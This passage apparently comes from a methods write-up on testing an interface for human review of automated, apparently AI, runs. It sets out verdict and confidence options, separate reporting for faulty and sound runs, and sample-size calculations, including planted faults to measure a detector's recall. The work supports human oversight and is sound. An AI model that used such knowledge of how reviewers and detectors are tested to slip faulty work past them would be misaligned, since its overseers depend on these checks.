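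| Verdict | Offer "sound", "faulty" and "can't tell", and have people name the fault | A lucky rejection shouldn't count as a catch |
| Confidence | Ask for a percentage with each verdict | Confidence can rise when accuracy doesn't |

The researchers should show each run in the new interface to some people and in the plain log to others, so that neither format gets an easier set of faults. They should also decide before the trial which runs have "can't tell" as the right answer.

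An evaluation should report results for faulty and sound runs separately, because if 16% of the runs are faulty, a person who approves everything will be right 84% of the time. It should also average confidence separately for right and wrong approvals. Otherwise, a display that only makes people more certain could look like an improvement.

The trial takes many hours of reviewing if faulty runs are as rare as they are in practice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 55% to 65% in the share of faulty runs recognised, researchers need about 370 judgements of faulty runs with each interface. The controlled trial had 24. The real number needed may be higher, because this estimate treats the judgements as independent, and verdicts from the same person or on the same run tend to be alike. If 16% of runs are faulty, 370 judgements require about 2,300 reviews per interface, or about 460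 hours for both interfaces at six minutes per review. If half the runs were faulty, about 150 hours would be enough, which helps explain why researchers prefer that design.

The fleet's two reviewers would need 46 working days for such a trial. A group of 46 reviewers from several companies could finish it in two days, with each person reviewing 50 runs a day, including eight faulty ones.

The company should test flagging separately, because at the fleet's base rate of 0.2%, people would have to review 185,000 runs with each interface to see 370 faulty ones. Software can process that many runs, so the company can measure the detector's recall with planted faults and save its reviewers' time for the part of the trial that requires them.
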